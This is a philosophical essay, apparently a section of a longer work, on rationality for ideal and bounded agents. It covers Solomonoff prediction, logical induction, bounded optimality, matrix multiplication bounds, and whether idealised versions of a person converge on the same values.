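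### An ideal that nobody can compute

Solomonoff thought his method could still be a "gold standard" for practical ones. We can't build a perfectly efficient heat engine either, but Kelvin used the idea of one to define temperature. A programmer can approximate Solomonoff's method by limiting the length and running time of the programs, and improve the approximation by raising those limits.

Kelvin and Joule could estimate how far a real gas thermometer was from the ideal, but nobody can estimate in general how far a computed prediction is from Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable method until someone chooses a machine, and the reasons for choosing one will look a lot like ordinary assumptions about the world.

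Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds that two common defences of Solomonoff prediction conflict. Critics object that the method depends on the choice of machine, and defenders reply that different versions will make the same predictions once they have enough data. Critics also object that nobody can compute it, and defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. But by Putnam's argument, every computable approximation fails to learn some computable pattern, so two approximations may disagree forever, and a defender who relies on approximations can't also use the first reply.

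These objections seem right, but the guarantee about combining forecasters still holds for any list, including one short enough for a laptop to handle. That is a good reason to combine methods instead of relying on one, though it doesn't determine which methods to include.

The same question arises for neural networks. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's adjustable numbers at random, before any training, and looked at which functions resulted. Simple functions, as judged by a measure based on a standard compression method, were much more common, and the researchers suggested a connection with Solomonoff. Sterkenburg thinks it would be more useful to treat this preference for simple functions as one particular bias and find out what kinds of data it suits.

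### Norton's local facts

John Norton argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that people have failed to find a universal rule for learning from evidence because there isn't one. In his view, whether an inference is good depends on facts about its subject. For example, a chemist who has melted a few samples of bismuth can infer that all samples melt at the same temperature, because bismuth is an element and samples of the same element generally have the same melting point. An inference of the same form about wax would be poor, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

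The word "generally" is needed because some elements come in several forms. White and red phosphorus, for example, melt at very different temperatures. The chemist is taking the risk that bismuth also has forms with different melting points. She knows she could reduce that risk by investigating whether it does, which she could not learn from a prior probability of 0.95.

On Norton's view, we can also explain what is wrong with "grue". Emeralds get their colour from traces of chromium or vanadium, which absorb the same light no matter when somebody digs the stone up. This is a better answer than entrenchment, because it would still be correct if everybody had grown up saying "grue".

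The main objection is that we need to know the background facts too. Chemists learned from experience that samples of an element melt at the same temperature. Their inference must have relied on further facts, and those on others. It seems this chain must go on forever, go round in a circle, or end in facts too meagre to support anything.

In *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, Norton (2013) replies that this objection assumes a hierarchy in which each fact rests on more basic ones. Real sciences don't seem to work that way. Thermometers and the theory of heat, for example, improved together. This describes mature sciences well, but it explains less about how learning begins, since babies have no scientific knowledge to rely on. Evolution may have given babies expectations that suit the world, which would explain why they learn successfully, but not why they are entitled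 to trust those expectations.

People can also agree on the facts and still disagree about what to infer. *The Facts of the Matter* argues that the main disputes between theories of induction are about the proper standards and aims of induction. For instance, two doctors who know everything about a drug trial may disagree about how strong the evidence should be before they call the drug effective, because one worries more about false hope and the other about missing a cure. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden 2021) discusses another challenge, Richard Dawid's imaginary physical system in which some inferences seem reasonable although no local fact supports them.

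A Bayesian can accept much of what Norton says by treating background facts as reasons for a particular prior. The chemist gives a high prior to "all samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature" because of what she knows about elements. Bayes' rule then keeps her probabilities consistent as new results come in, but her confidence in the generalization comes mostly from her knowledge of chemistry.

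### Vague statements and new ideas

Ngo has criticised Bayesianism for a different reason. His earlier post *Against strong bayesianism* rejected the idea that Bayesian reasoning is the ideal of rationality, though it did not object to Bayesian statistics. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, he objects that Bayesianism deals with statements that are either true or false, while much of what people believe is only roughly true. If someone asks whether there is any water in the fridge, "yes, in the cells of the aubergine" is correct but not what they meant. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, and so that there are no mountains. By the laws of probability, someone who is 90% confident that the Earth is a sphere should be at least 90% confident that there are no mountains. Ngo concludes that we should think in terms of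 models, which can be closer to the truth or further from it, instead of separate statements.

John Wentworth replied that rough statements usually have a more exact version. If a shop is "500 metres away", the possible error is measured in metres, not degrees of truth. A Bayesian can be 95% confident that the distance is between 450 and 550 metres. Another commenter pointed out that models consist of statements too. In Solomonoff's method, for example, a model is a computer program, and we can describe it completely by listing which of its bits are 1s.

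These replies deal with the shop and the sphere, but Ngo has a harder case. A friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, and Ngo asks whether that includes people who have genetically engineered themselves into a new species. If the friend had never thought about it, there may be no fact about what he meant. Wentworth would treat the meaning as an unknown quantity that stays uncertain even if we know everything about the physical world. Ngo answers that vagueness and uncertainty are different, and he seems to be right, because the friend has left the question undecided rather than failed to learn the answer. The friend could decide it now and give a probability for the more exact claim, so a Bayesian doesn't need degrees of truth to handle this case.

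Ngo's better argument is about where hypotheses come from. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, and one bit rules out half the possibilities. This works well for guessing a stranger's name. But Ngo says that if everyone with a PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit towards uniting quantum theory with general relativity, they would have finished long ago. They haven't because most of the work is in constructing a theory worth testing, and Bayes' rule only compares theories that somebody has already constructed. Solomonoff's method avoids this work by starting with every computable theory. Ngo thinks this is too different from anything a real agent could do to count as an idealised version of it. He regards Bayesianism as a special case, for situations where we have already listed the possible hypotheses and exactly one of them is true. He hopes someone will formalise the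 general case, but admits he can't yet define degrees of truth.

Bayesian updating also requires people to see every logical consequence of their beliefs. Anyone certain of the rules of arithmetic should already be certain whether 8,633 is prime, without doing any division. Ngo mentions logical induction as an alternative that drops this requirement. Even someone with a perfect prior would need a method like this, because she would still have to decide how confident to be that 8,633 is prime before she had finished checking.

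## What is rational for an agent with limited time and memory?

A person who wonders whether 8,633 is prime has to decide if checking is worth the effort. Someone writing a maths test should probably check, while someone with five seconds left in a quiz should guess. An ideal reasoner never has to make this decision, because it can think without using any time or memory.

### Why the ideal doesn't scale down

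It is often unclear what it means for an agent to copy the ideal reasoner as closely as time allows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The laws of probability require giving this claim a probability of 0 or 1, but 10% seems sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit.

Limits can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose they play exactly 100 rounds. Perfect reasoners will betray each other in the last round, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the 99th round either, and so on back to the first. But the mathematician Abraham Neyman showed that players with limited memory can settle into cooperating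 in almost every round. In the simplest case, neither player can count to 100, so neither can wait until the last round to betray the other. Two such players may well do better than two perfect reasoners.

We could instead ask the agent to take into account the resources that thinking uses. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1971, using chess as an example. A player with three minutes left should examine the moves most worth examining. But working out which moves those are also takes time, so she could ask whether it is worth the time, and then whether that question is worth asking. If she demands a justification at every stage, she will run out of time before she moves.

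### The best program for a machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed judging the rationality of an agent's program. They pointed out that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem, and that designers control the program rather than its individual actions or computations. Let *V*(*p*, *M*, *E*) be the average score of program *p* when machine *M* runs it in a class of environments *E*. The program is bounded-optimal if no other program that *M* can run has a higher *V*.

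For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them must get the best average results in tournament chess games against a given group of grandmasters. It might misjudge some positions that a slower program would get right, but it wouldn't keep running out of time.

Russell and Subramanian apply the idea to a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters. Suppose it has a quick method that takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one that takes 3 seconds and is right 95% of the time. The machine should use the quick method if the next letter always arrives after 2 seconds, and the slow one if it always arrives after 5 seconds. If both delays are equally likely and the machine can't predict which will occur, it should run the quick method first and then the slow one, and use the best answer it has when the next letter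 arrives. It will then be right (60% + 95%)/2 = 77.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the quick method alone and 47.5% for the slow one.

This stops the regress because the machine only has to run a program that does better than the alternatives, without justifying its way of thinking. Somebody still has to find that program, and the search itself takes time and computation. Russell and Subramanian can find it for the mail sorter, but they admit they can't identify the best chess program for the small computer. So bounded optimality is an exact criterion of success, but it tells us how to design the program only in simple cases.

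This definition also makes rationality depend on the machine and the environments. If we double the speed of the mail sorter, the slow method takes 1.5 seconds and becomes the better choice even when letters arrive every 2 seconds. Russell and Subramanian reduce the dependence on the machine with a weaker standard, which roughly ignores any difference that a machine faster by some fixed factor would remove. But they still need a probability for each environment, and a program that is best for one mixture of letters may be poor for another. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same difficulty, but it seems less serious here because the owner of a mail sorter can find out what letters people send.

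### Beliefs as market prices

Bounded optimality doesn't specify how confident an agent should be about a digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI approached that question by imagining a market. Every mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent sets a price for each share, and the price is its degree of belief, so 10 cents means 10%. Meanwhile, a slow process outputs one theorem after another.

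The traders are computer programs that buy and sell at these prices. A trader exploits the market if its potential profits grow without limit while its potential losses never exceed some fixed amount. The agent is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Suppose the price of a claim kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time, forever. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle. Suppose instead that the agent charges 70 cents for the claim that a certain program will output 0, and 70 cents for the claim that it will output 1. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.40 and never has to pay out more than $1. If the agent kept making this mistake with similar pairs, the trader could exploit it, so the agent must learn that such claims exclude each other, even before it can work out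 which is true.

The same reasoning applies to π. If the agent keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents, a trader who keeps selling will make about 5 cents a share on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes the general point that if the prices miss a pattern that an efficient method can find, a clever trader can profit from it.

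Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a computer can set such prices. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one firm in which traders later on the list count for less. Every day it uses the firm's strategy to find prices at which the firm can make almost nothing. This takes much longer than any trader needs, so the result doesn't contradict Putnam's argument. Someone with enough time to run the whole market could still construct a pattern that the algorithm fails to predict.

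"Efficient" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) discusses the idea that this is the right way to make "feasible" precise, as Turing's definition is for calculation by rote. The efficiency definition fits less closely than Turing's, since a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient although it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps when *n* is 10.

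The main achievement of logical induction is that one condition implies many properties that people had separately wanted a theory of good reasoning to have. A logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it learns what its own beliefs are and trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones. This is the fruitfulness that Carnap looked for. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only to have captured "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts, which seems fair.

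The biggest gap is that the guarantees are only about what happens eventually. If we replaced the first trillion days of prices with nonsense, the agent would still be a logical inductor. We also can't calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a formula told us, for any theorem and any level of confidence below 100%, the day after which the price would stay above that level. We could then find out whether any claim can be proved by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a day on which the price was too low for a theorem. One search would have to succeed, because the price of a claim that can't be proved never approaches $1. We would then have the procedure Hilbert wanted, which Church and Turing showed doesn't exist.

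Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm wastes computing power and has no way to prioritize which questions it works on. It can therefore describe how confident the person in the quiz should eventually be, but it can't help her decide how confident to be in the next five seconds.

### Agents inside the world

Russell and Subramanian, like Legg and Hutter, assume that the agent is separate from its environment. But a real agent is part of the world, so a power cut can stop it from thinking and a rival can read its program. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant named the resulting problems "embedded agency" in 2018.

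A computer can't store a complete description of the building it is in, because the description would have to include everything in the computer's memory as well as everything else in the building. So none of the hypotheses it can write out in full is the true account of its surroundings, although Bayesian methods usually assume that one of the hypotheses is true.

An agent that can reason about its own program faces another problem. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and chooses by trying to prove what each choice would lead to. If it proved that it would take the $5, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I will get nothing", because standard logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. It might then take the $5 for that reason, which would make its first conclusion correct. People avoid this because they can imagine doing things they know they won't do, but researchers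 have not agreed on how a program should do the same.

Newcomb's predictor doesn't fit Russell and Subramanian's definition either, because she responds to how the agent decides as well as to what it does. We could let the score depend directly on the agent's program, but an agent already facing the boxes would still need a way to reason about its options.

### An equal split of the money

Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, applies ideas like these to people. Psychologists work out the best way for a mind with limited time and memory to do a task, then compare it with what people do. For example, people who estimate a quantity by starting from a suggested number usually adjust it too little. If every adjustment takes effort, stopping early may be the best compromise between effort and accuracy.

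The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies ecological rationality, the fit between a simple rule and the environment where someone uses it. He doesn't think people usually find their rules by weighing the time and effort that thinking takes. He also argues that a simple rule can be both quicker and more accurate than a complicated one.

One of his favourite examples is dividing your money equally among the available investments. According to the standard theory, investors should estimate each investment's average return, how much it varies and how it moves with the others, then calculate the best mixture. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 such models on seven data sets, choosing each mixture using past data and judging it on later results. None of the models consistently beat an equal split on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return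 an investor would accept instead of the risky one, or the amount of trading required.

DeMiguel and colleagues explain this by estimation error. With 25 investments, the standard theory requires estimates of 25 average returns, 25 measures of variation and 300 measures of how pairs move together. The averages are especially hard to estimate. Suppose two unrelated funds each have returns with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points a year. After ten years, the measured difference between their average returns will typically be wrong by about 9 points, so a fund that looks much better may only have been lucky. Reducing the typical error to 1 point would take 800 years of data. Treating these estimates as exact puts too much money into the lucky funds. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with 25 investments, the standard approach would need about 250 years of data (3,000 months) to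 beat the equal split.

Gigerenzer cites a figure of about 500 years, but Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, finds the research behind it "messier". "None is consistently better" doesn't mean that the equal split always won. Hedge Fund Alpha also points out that the tests used portfolios of stocks instead of individual stocks. DeMiguel and colleagues had noted that this favours the equal split, because portfolios are already diversified and ignoring the differences between them loses less.

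Even if we accept the result, it doesn't refute expected utility. Someone who maximises it should allow for her uncertainty about the averages, and if she has little reason to think any fund is better than another, she will put similar amounts into each. But several of the 14 models were designed to reduce estimation error, and they didn't consistently beat an equal split either. A defender can reply that these models allowed for uncertainty in the wrong way. She would have to specify the right way in advance, because otherwise no result could count against her.

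The study is also about a shortage of data more than a shortage of time or memory. An investor with an unlimited computer and ten years of prices would still not know which fund was best. So the study supports Gigerenzer's claim that more calculation can make decisions worse. A resource-rational analyst can agree, since she judges a rule by its results after accounting for all the resources it uses. They disagree mainly about whether it helps to look for the *best* rule. That seems worthwhile for the mail sorter, whose options we can list. An investor who doesn't know what the next thirty years will be like may do better to look for a rule that has worked in many different conditions.

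### Do better algorithms get more complicated?

Even if an equal split is a good rule, good bounded reasoning may not be simple in general. A commenter in the 2018 debate about Ngo's essay argued this using the example of matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers into a third. The school method takes about *n*³ multiplications for grids with *n* rows. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. By repeating the method on blocks of a larger grid, he reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later methods reduced it to about 2.37, but they were far more complicated. The commenter concluded that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, and that the same may be true of methods of reasoning.

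Vanessa Kosoy replied that there were probably two possibilities. There might be a lowest exponent, with an algorithm that approaches it and a proof that nothing can do better, both simple enough for people to understand. Or the algorithms might get more complicated as the exponent fell, and mathematicians could prove that they do. Either way, a fairly simple theory would describe what the algorithms can achieve. She expected a theory of intelligence to be like this, and to predict how intelligence depends on a program's length and the computing power it uses.

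The commenter's pattern continued for several years. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024) lowered the exponent from 2.371552 to 2.371339 by solving optimisation problems that were "significantly larger and more complex than in prior work". In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues used machine learning to lower it to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*.

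Then, in October, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that the exponent is at most 9/4. The proof relied on a different idea, and mathematicians soon simplified it. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) shows how to obtain *c* + 2 products of polynomials from *c* multiplications. The method combines the polynomials so that most of the unwanted terms cancel, which leaves room in the answer for one more product. Repeating this gives algorithms with exponents as close to 9/4 as we like. The algorithms get larger as their exponents approach 9/4, but one fairly short recipe produces them all. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proves that these ingredients can't give an exponent below 9/4.

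In November OpenAI claimed that no other ingredients can either. If that is right, Kosoy's first possibility has largely come true, although a machine found the proofs. Mathematicians have reason to wait before accepting the claim. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that the version OpenAI wrote for computer checking covers only methods that never use division. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, mentions an incompatible claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the true exponent is 2.

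A more general reply to the commenter comes from *asymptotes in asymptotics* (Sheffield, 2023), which explains that a short program can already match the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication, whatever it is. The program runs all other programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, and checks every answer they produce. To check whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, it picks a random column of numbers *v* and tests whether *A*(*Bv*) equals *Cv*. This takes only about *n*² steps, and repeating it a few times makes a mistake very unlikely. But a good 50-bit program might get only one step in 2⁵⁰, so the answer could take about a quadrillion times longer than if we had known which program to run.

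Kosoy's second possibility also occurs. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest algorithm: for any program that solves one of them, another solves it in about the square root of the time. In Sheffield's version of the proof, the faster programs use longer and longer tables of stored answers. There is no limit on the length of these programs, even though the theorem about them can be stated in one sentence.

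So the commenter's example doesn't show that a theory of bounded reasoning must be complicated, and Kosoy's reply seems right on that point. But a simple theory of what algorithms can achieve may be little help to an agent with a deadline. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because it needs far too much computation for anyone to use it on a grid of realistic size. The commenter also said that machine learning can produce programs that work well but are long and hard to prove anything about. Engineers who want to know how such a program will behave in the next five seconds would have to study that program, or find a theory that covers small problems as well as very large ones.

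## Is there one right way to make a given mind more rational?

Russell and Subramanian could say which program was best for a mail sorter because its owner had already decided what the machine was for. A person who wants to become more rational has no owner to decide this for her. Besides learning more and thinking harder, she has to work out what she wants, and some of her wants conflict. Many philosophers say that what is good for her, or what she really values, is whatever a better-informed and more rational version of her would want. This gives a definite answer only if the different ways of improving her would lead to the same wants.

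### Two kinds of ideal self

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a simple case. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense, Fred wants box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a general account of this type. He held that a person's good is what he would want himself to pursue if he considered his situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. This improved self advises the real one. A fully informed Fred would not need a guidebook to Lisbon, but he might want the real Fred to buy one. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such accounts to the intuitions that what is good for you must be connected to what can move you and that your motives improve when you know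 more.

Railton's account starts from Fred's character and circumstances and changes only what he knows and how well he reasons, though his desires may change as a result. Yudkowsky goes further. He proposed that a very powerful AI should try to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together.

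The ideal self Yudkowsky describes can therefore lose desires that no fact would remove. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of what Fred really wants. He holds fixed Fred's own view of which parts of himself should count.

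Yudkowsky also worried about ideal selves that people can't understand. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, he thought this was a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. Later in the same essay, he decided that rules about how much influence such selves should have might not belong in the AI's starting design.

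### Can an adviser compare every life?

An adviser who ranks all your possible lives has to know what each would be like. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that accounts of well-being that rely on such an adviser are unworkable for this reason. As the forum post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument, some experiences teach people things they can't learn from a description, so the adviser would need to live the lives herself. If she remembers falling in love in earlier lives, she can't know what it is like to fall in love for the first time in a later one. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts at different times may conflict.

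*Against utilitarianism* replies that an adviser doesn't have to be infallible. People compare lives imperfectly all the time, and a commenter easily preferred a day with a good book to a day of attacks by angry baboons. This is a reasonable defence of asking an imaginary adviser for guidance, but if the adviser's wishes are what *make* a life good, it is unclear what she could be wrong about. A comment on the post quotes a related point from the philosopher David Enoch, that we check the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If it were five o'clock whenever your watch showed five, you would have no such reason to check.

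Rosati (1995) doubted that an adviser who understood every life could still have preferences of her own. In the review *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin (1995) explains Rosati's worry by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice of life. You can try liquorice and peach without changing your tastes. But someone who chooses between a life of close attention to other people and a life of determined obtuseness is also choosing which feelings to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might adapt so completely to each that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

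Rosati also pointed out that you may not care what your adviser wants. A woman who bluntly lists her friends' faults may be unmoved to hear that a kinder version of her would stop. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies that personal ideals are among the things that motivate people. The advice therefore appeals to something the blunt woman cares about if she already wishes she were kinder, but Rosati's objection still holds if she has no such wish.

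Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that we could save the account by requiring the adviser to know everything the person is *capable* of knowing. That would keep the adviser recognisably human. Murphy (1999) likewise quotes Sobel's remark that the limits that these accounts remove help to shape our capacity to value things. But what someone is capable of knowing depends on how much time, teaching and help she gets, so we would still have to choose a limit on these.

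### Choosing a procedure

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had been inclined to accept this kind of view, argues that cases like Fred's make improving a mind look easier than it is. Fred already knows what he wants and is wrong only about where to find it. Similarly, if a robot had the instruction "make paperclips" stored in one part of its program, engineers could make the robot more intelligent and check that the instruction stayed the same. Human beings don't seem to have such a part. They have a tangle of desires, habits and principles, which the improvement is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values.

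Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but it turns most of its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. If your ideal self has read everything, she is an egoist. She thinks the book opened her eyes, while you think it would brainwash you. You both know what the book says and what it does to people, so more information won't settle who is right.

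You could choose a procedure by your present standards and leave the novel out, but those standards may conflict, change with your mood, or be poor. For example, an eighteen-year-old boy might want his ideal self to ignore any evidence against what he believes now. We could instead ask which procedure he would choose if he were more rational, but we would first need to know what counts as making him more rational. If a procedure produces someone who approves of it, that is little evidence that the procedure is right, because a skilled brainwasher could produce the same approval.

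Ngo had raised the same difficulty in 2018, when he told his friend that there might be no canonical way to scale him up. He also used it to support a broader claim, which he calls "moral indefinability", that no ethical theory can both give acceptable answers to every moral dilemma and be as simple, precise and free of arbitrary rules as we would like. His main reason is that moral intuitions evolved under several different pressures to help small groups cooperate, not to give consistent answers about cases on a vastly larger scale.

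For example, most people think killing a child is terrible but not having one is fine. Many also think human extinction would be terrible even if it happened because nobody had children. Ngo expects that we will eventually have to accept a theory with gaps, vague principles or arbitrary boundaries, such as one that applies different rules once a certain number of lives are at stake. He cites theorems by Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that we can avoid some unwelcome conclusions about population only by accepting others. These theorems prove that certain principles conflict, but after more thought, people might still find one of them easy to give up.

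### Loyalty and impartiality

The same person can reach different views by reflecting in a different order. Suppose Nadia has discovered that her brother is cheating on his taxes. She values loyalty, which favors keeping quiet, and impartiality, which favors treating him as she would a stranger. Each value has a strength of 8 out of 10.

She then hears two arguments. One is that loyalty is unfair, because it is only luck that this man is her brother. It persuades her to the extent that she values impartiality. The other is that impartiality is cold, because someone who cares no more for her brother than for a stranger is a poor sister. It persuades her to the extent that she values loyalty. Suppose each argument reduces the strength of the value it attacks by three-quarters of the current strength of the value it appeals to.

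If Nadia hears the argument against loyalty first, loyalty falls by 6, to 2. The argument against impartiality relies on her loyalty, which is now weak, so impartiality falls by only 1.5, to 6.5. If she hears the arguments in the opposite order, impartiality falls to 2 and loyalty to 6.5.

| What Nadia hears | Loyalty | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| Against loyalty, then against impartiality | 2 | 6.5 |
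| Against impartiality, then against loyalty | 6.5 | 2 |
| Both at once | 2 | 2 |

One Nadia reports her brother and another protects him, although they started with the same values and have heard the same arguments. Hearing the arguments again doesn't make them agree. If the first Nadia hears both a second time, in either order, her loyalty falls to zero, and the argument against impartiality no longer affects her. The second Nadia loses her impartiality in the same way. Hearing both arguments at once, which may seem fairer, produces a third Nadia, who cares little about loyalty or impartiality.

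Whether the order of the arguments matters depends on the rule. If each argument removed 4 points, Nadia would end with 4 and 4 in either order. Nobody knows how often real reflection resembles the first rule, though moral arguments usually work by appealing to something the listener already values.

Other people's preferences may never settle. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses people who would prefer whichever life they didn't choose, and raises the question of how unstable preferences can set a stable standard. In a smaller example from Yudkowsky, you wouldn't want a banana if you got one but would complain if you didn't.

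### The same person, far more intelligent

We describe one another as having beliefs and goals because it helps us predict what people will do. If Fred wants a diamond and wrongly thinks it is in box A, we can predict that he will open box A and be disappointed. We can also say what he would do with slightly better information. But when we talk about the same Fred made far more intelligent, we rely on this description to determine something that nobody has ever used it to predict.

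A small improvement to a mind preserves the person in several ways at once. A well-rested Nadia keeps her main values, changes her mind only for reasons her tired self would accept, and reaches conclusions she could explain to that tired self. A large improvement may preserve the person in some of these ways but not others. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. This being says that the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake by comparison. He began as Carlsmith and may have accepted every step, but the real Carlsmith can't understand what this being wants.

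A club chess player known for reckless attacks could become stronger and keep the same taste for danger. But a perfect player never makes an unsound attack, so perfect play would remove much of the club player's style. The style could survive only in choices between equally good moves. Some of a person's character may also consist of mistakes, in which case removing every mistake would leave less of the person than we expected.

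### Convergence and choice

The most hopeful reply is that all the reasonable procedures may lead to much the same values. If both Nadias eventually found an argument that led them to agree again, it wouldn't matter which of them we consulted. Yudkowsky thought that different starting definitions might converge or might settle into different stable results. If there were several good endpoints, he was fine with that ("okay. Whatever") as long as the future was a nice place to live. That may be sensible, but it gives up the idea that one endpoint is what people really wanted. Agreement could also have a bad cause. Carlsmith mentions the possibility of an idea so seductive that every version of him would accept it on the way to full information.

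Some people argue that we should anyway act as if the procedures converge, because if they don't, no result is better than another and we lose nothing. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that this is true only for people who don't yet have firm values. If Nadia is already sure she should stand by her brother, and she follows a procedure that happens to convince her otherwise, she has given up something she cares about for no good reason.

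We could also keep only what all the reasonable ideal selves agree on. Both Nadias would refuse to help their brother poison a witness, so helping him would be a mistake for her. Carlsmith is similarly confident that hardly any of his ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. This approach is useful, but it doesn't tell Nadia what to do about the taxes. It also requires a list of reasonable procedures, and a longer list will usually leave less agreement. The result resembles the incomplete preferences of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* accepts this incompleteness and suggests that lives on which our informed selves disagree are incomparable.

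Carlsmith himself thinks people partly create their values by choosing, which includes choosing which ideal selves to listen to. He doesn't think who you are is a fixed fact that you could discover by working out what you would want in other circumstances. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self. Nadia could likewise decide that she doesn't want to become someone who would report her brother, whatever argument would lead her to do it. This fits how people use imaginary advisers, but it weakens the adviser's authority, because Nadia can dismiss any adviser who disagrees with her. She can still be wrong about facts, including the consequences of her choice, but no ideal self can overrule her on what to value.

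Ngo would rather tolerate the indefiniteness. He compares moral claims to tastes in food, which no simple theory captures, and thinks we can aim for "lots of good things" without defining them exactly or pushing any definition to its limit. This is good advice for most decisions, but it is harder to follow when someone has to write the definition down, as Yudkowsky's programmers would. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop or call a programmer if people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate. That is safer than guessing, but the programmers would then have to decide what to do without the answer they had hoped for.

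Ngo also objects that appealing to an ideal self only passes the question to someone else, because that self might accept his arguments and conclude that morality has no precise definition. Passing a question on helps when the other person knows something that doesn't depend on being asked, as when Fred asks someone who has looked inside the boxes or a patient asks a doctor. But Nadia's ideal self has all the facts about the taxes and still has to weigh loyalty against impartiality, so if she asks what that self would want, she has to do the weighing herself. Ngo says that reflection is almost always a good way to find out what is best but a bad way to *define* it, and Nadia's case supports him. She should hear both arguments before she calls the tax office, but the view she ends up with may depend on which she heard first.
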